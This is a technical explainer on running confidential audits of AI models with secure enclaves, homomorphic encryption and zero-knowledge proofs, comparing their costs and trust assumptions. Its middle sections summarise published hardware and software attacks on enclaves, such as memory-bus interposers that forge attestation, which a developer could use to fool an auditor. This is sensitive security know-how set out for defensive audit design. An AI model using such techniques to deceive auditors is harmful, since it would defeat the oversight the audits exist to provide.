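An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the prompts, so AVERI still had to place considerable trust in it. The test does show that a commercial model can be run on a private benchmark inside an enclave.

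### Earlier tests and their costs

A much smaller 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot tested the software and the coordination between the organisations, but did not protect a proprietary model.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) directly measured the overhead of an enclave. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which supported only CPUs, and reduced the model to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The GPU in the last column ran it at 16 bits.

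| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by only 10%, but the price more than doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine with some cores reserved for other work. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for a processor without an enclave. Most of the enclave's extra cost over the GPU comes from using an ordinary processor, so enclaves that include a GPU should be far cheaper.

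Schnabl and colleagues also address the problem of a developer swapping models after an audit. Their enclave signs a statement linking the digests of the model, the test code and the prompts to the result, and publishes it in a public log. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which runs a model only if its digest matches the one in the log. This enclave also signs each reply, so a customer can check that the audited model produced it. The scheme works only if the developer is willing to serve customers from enclaves.

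Large models are harder to fit in GPU memory. An H100 has 80 GB, enough for at most 40 billion 16-bit weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to such clusters.

### Physical attacks

The main objection to enclaves is that someone with access to the machine can break them cheaply. The attacker inserts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

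In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that records traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. (Paillier avoids this by using fresh randomness for each encryption.) The researchers recorded the ciphertexts while an Intel processor signed an attestation report, matched them with ciphertexts of known values, and recovered a key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could then sign a false report for any software. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running programs with no protection.

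De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a newer, even cheaper attack in *DDRop*. They built an interposer from $159 of parts that makes the memory module discard selected writes. The processor then reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, they used this to replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one, so their machine passed attestation. In TDX's default mode, they could also switch someone else's protected machine into debug mode and copy its memory unencrypted. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on this type of memory could only read data and had to slow the machine down.

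If a developer used this attack in an audit, the auditor would receive a valid report for the agreed program but send its prompts to a different program.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for the *TEE.fail* attack, because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware, but notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack.

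De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that their attack needs only brief, one-time physical access to the machine. A technician could install the interposer, someone could add it during delivery, or a government could demand access. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the machine is in a secure location, or accepting only chips known to be there.

The auditor's prompts are therefore most at risk when the machine is in the developer's data centre, and the developer's weights are most at risk when it is on the auditor's premises. A guarded data centre that belongs to neither party is a better choice, although both then have to trust its staff.

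### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks use only software. *Mior* (2026) interferes with AMD's enclaves as the machine starts, so that important memory protections are never set up. The operator can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD enclaves through traces in the processor's cache.

Manufacturers treat software attacks differently. AMD assigned *SKYFALL* an official vulnerability number. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to an attack in which a cloud provider infers secrets from patterns of memory use, and says that programs inside the enclave can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines. When a manufacturer releases a fix, the auditor can use attestation to reject any machine whose report shows an older version.

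SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a further weakness in attestation. Researchers showed that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the user noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

GPU enclaves are also hard for outsiders to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) found that Nvidia's design has many paths for moving data between the CPU and GPU, and that some of its software is available only in compiled form.

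### Proving that a committed model produced an output

Zero-knowledge proofs need no special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, then runs the model on a prompt and sends the auditor the output and a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain the general method. The developer writes the whole network as a circuit C, a long list of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. If x is the prompt, w the secret weights and y the output, the developer has to prove that it knows weights for which

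C(x, w) = y.

To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the prover first has to convert all the numbers to integers, as with Paillier. It then encodes every intermediate result of the calculation in a polynomial, commits to the polynomial, and reveals its values at a few random points. The auditor uses these values to check that the calculation follows the rules of the circuit.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million, or 2^20, and there are 2^255 points to choose from, a false polynomial matches the correct one at a random point with a probability of at most 2^20 / 2^255, or 2^−235. In practice, the developer derives the random points from a digest of its commitment, so it can't choose them freely, and the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check later.

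Non-linear steps are hard to express as additions and multiplications, so the developer uses a public table of inputs and outputs. For the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the table contains pairs such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). The developer proves that each pair it used is in the table, without revealing which one.

### How large a model developers can prove

Proofs are small and quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. One 183-kilobyte proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check.

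The largest models in recent work on zero-knowledge proofs have 13 billion weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a model of that size. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one token from a trillion-weight model would take about 19 hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such proofs as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

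*zkLLMPoT* (2026) also covers models with up to 13 billion weights, but its proofs are about training. Its proving times are estimates for a complete proof, calculated by adding separate measurements for each type of operation.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Each layer adds about 6.9 kilobytes to the proof. That figure covers layers up to 768 numbers wide, while those of Llama-3-8B are 4,096 wide.

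Zero-knowledge proofs don't help with task B, in which the auditor's prompts are secret, because the developer has to know the prompt to run the model and produce the proof. They are better suited to tasks A and C, in which both parties know the prompts and the auditor needs evidence that the activations are genuine.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor can reduce the work by checking only some replies, or only part of each calculation. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, a system in which the provider commits to all its replies but proves only a random sample. If the provider proved 1% of them at zkLLM's speed, proving would take an average of about four seconds per reply.

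*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces the full proof with a spot check. The developer commits to every activation in the network, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The auditor then asks the developer to reveal the activations along one path through the network and the weights that connect them. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, but takes only 12 milliseconds to check. The disadvantage is that every check reveals some of the developer's weights.

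Jin and colleagues avoid this by combining spot checks with an enclave. The provider runs the model on its normal GPUs and commits to the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. Later, the auditor picks a block at random. An enclave loads only that block's weights, repeats the calculation and reports whether the result matches the commitment. Because the enclave never has to hold the whole model, one on an ordinary processor is enough.

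Suppose a model has eight blocks and the provider falsifies one of them in every reply. Checking one random block per reply would have a 1/8 chance of catching the provider each time, and a 93% chance over 20 replies. A provider that runs a cheaper model to save money would have to falsify most of the blocks, so the auditor would probably catch it sooner. But the comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, which gives the provider a little room to alter the numbers.

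### Comparing the three approaches

| | Homomorphic encryption | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | The encryption, and the developer to use the right model | The chip manufacturers, the agreed code and everyone with access to the machine | The proof system, and that the commitment is to the right model |
| Hidden from the auditor | Weights and activations | Weights and activations | Weights, and activations if they are not part of the output |
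| Hidden from the developer | The auditor's prompts or reference | The auditor's prompts or reference | Nothing |
| Does it catch a substituted model? | No | Yes, if the report covers the weights and is genuine | Yes, for every output the developer proves |
| Cost | Linear CKA with Paillier for 500 prompts: about 11 hours on one core, for a model of any size. Whole network with CKKS: 94.5 seconds for 8 billion weights and 128 tokens | Less than 5% extra on one GPU, according to Nvidia | 388 seconds for 7 billion weights, up to 15 minutes per token for 13 billion |

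In all three cases, the auditor can still learn something from the agreed result. The figures also cover different amounts of work. The time for linear CKA excludes running the models, which each party does normally, while the other figures are for running a network or proving its computation.

An enclave is currently the only practical choice when the prompts are secret and the model is a large commercial one. When both parties know the prompts, they can use either an encrypted comparison, where the auditor must trust the developer to be honest, or an enclave, where both must trust the hardware.

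### Combining an enclave with an encrypted comparison

If both parties trust an enclave with their secrets, it can compute the similarity score directly, without Paillier. Encryption becomes useful when the auditor wants the enclave to confirm which model ran but does not want to give it a secret, such as a probe. A successful attack on the attestation spoils one audit, but a leaked probe cannot be reused in any later audit.

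In task C, for example, the developer could run the enclave in its own data centre:

1. The enclave loads the model and checks that its digest matches the developer's commitment.
2. It runs the shared prompts and keeps the activations.
3. The auditor sends its probe, encrypted under its own Paillier key.
4. The enclave combines the activations with the encrypted probe, blinds the result, and signs it along with the model's digest.
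5. The auditor checks the signature and decrypts the reading.

Someone who broke into this enclave would find the developer's own weights and Paillier ciphertexts. The weights never leave the developer's premises, and the probe stays secret as long as the Paillier key is secure. For a probe with 4,096 weights, the encrypted part would again take about 14 seconds per reply. Bicakci suggests a similar division for grant applications, running the language model in an enclave and using encrypted computation for small, sensitive steps such as combining scores.

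The developer has physical access to the machine and could forge the attestation. The parties could repeat the audit on enclaves from two manufacturers, so that the developer would have to break both. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this normally puts secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in either enclave is enough to expose them. Encrypting the probe avoids that risk for the auditor, because neither enclave holds the probe in readable form. But researchers have published ways to forge attestation on both Intel and AMD machines, so a determined developer could still forge both attestations. For a few prompts, the auditor could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which does not depend on the hardware.
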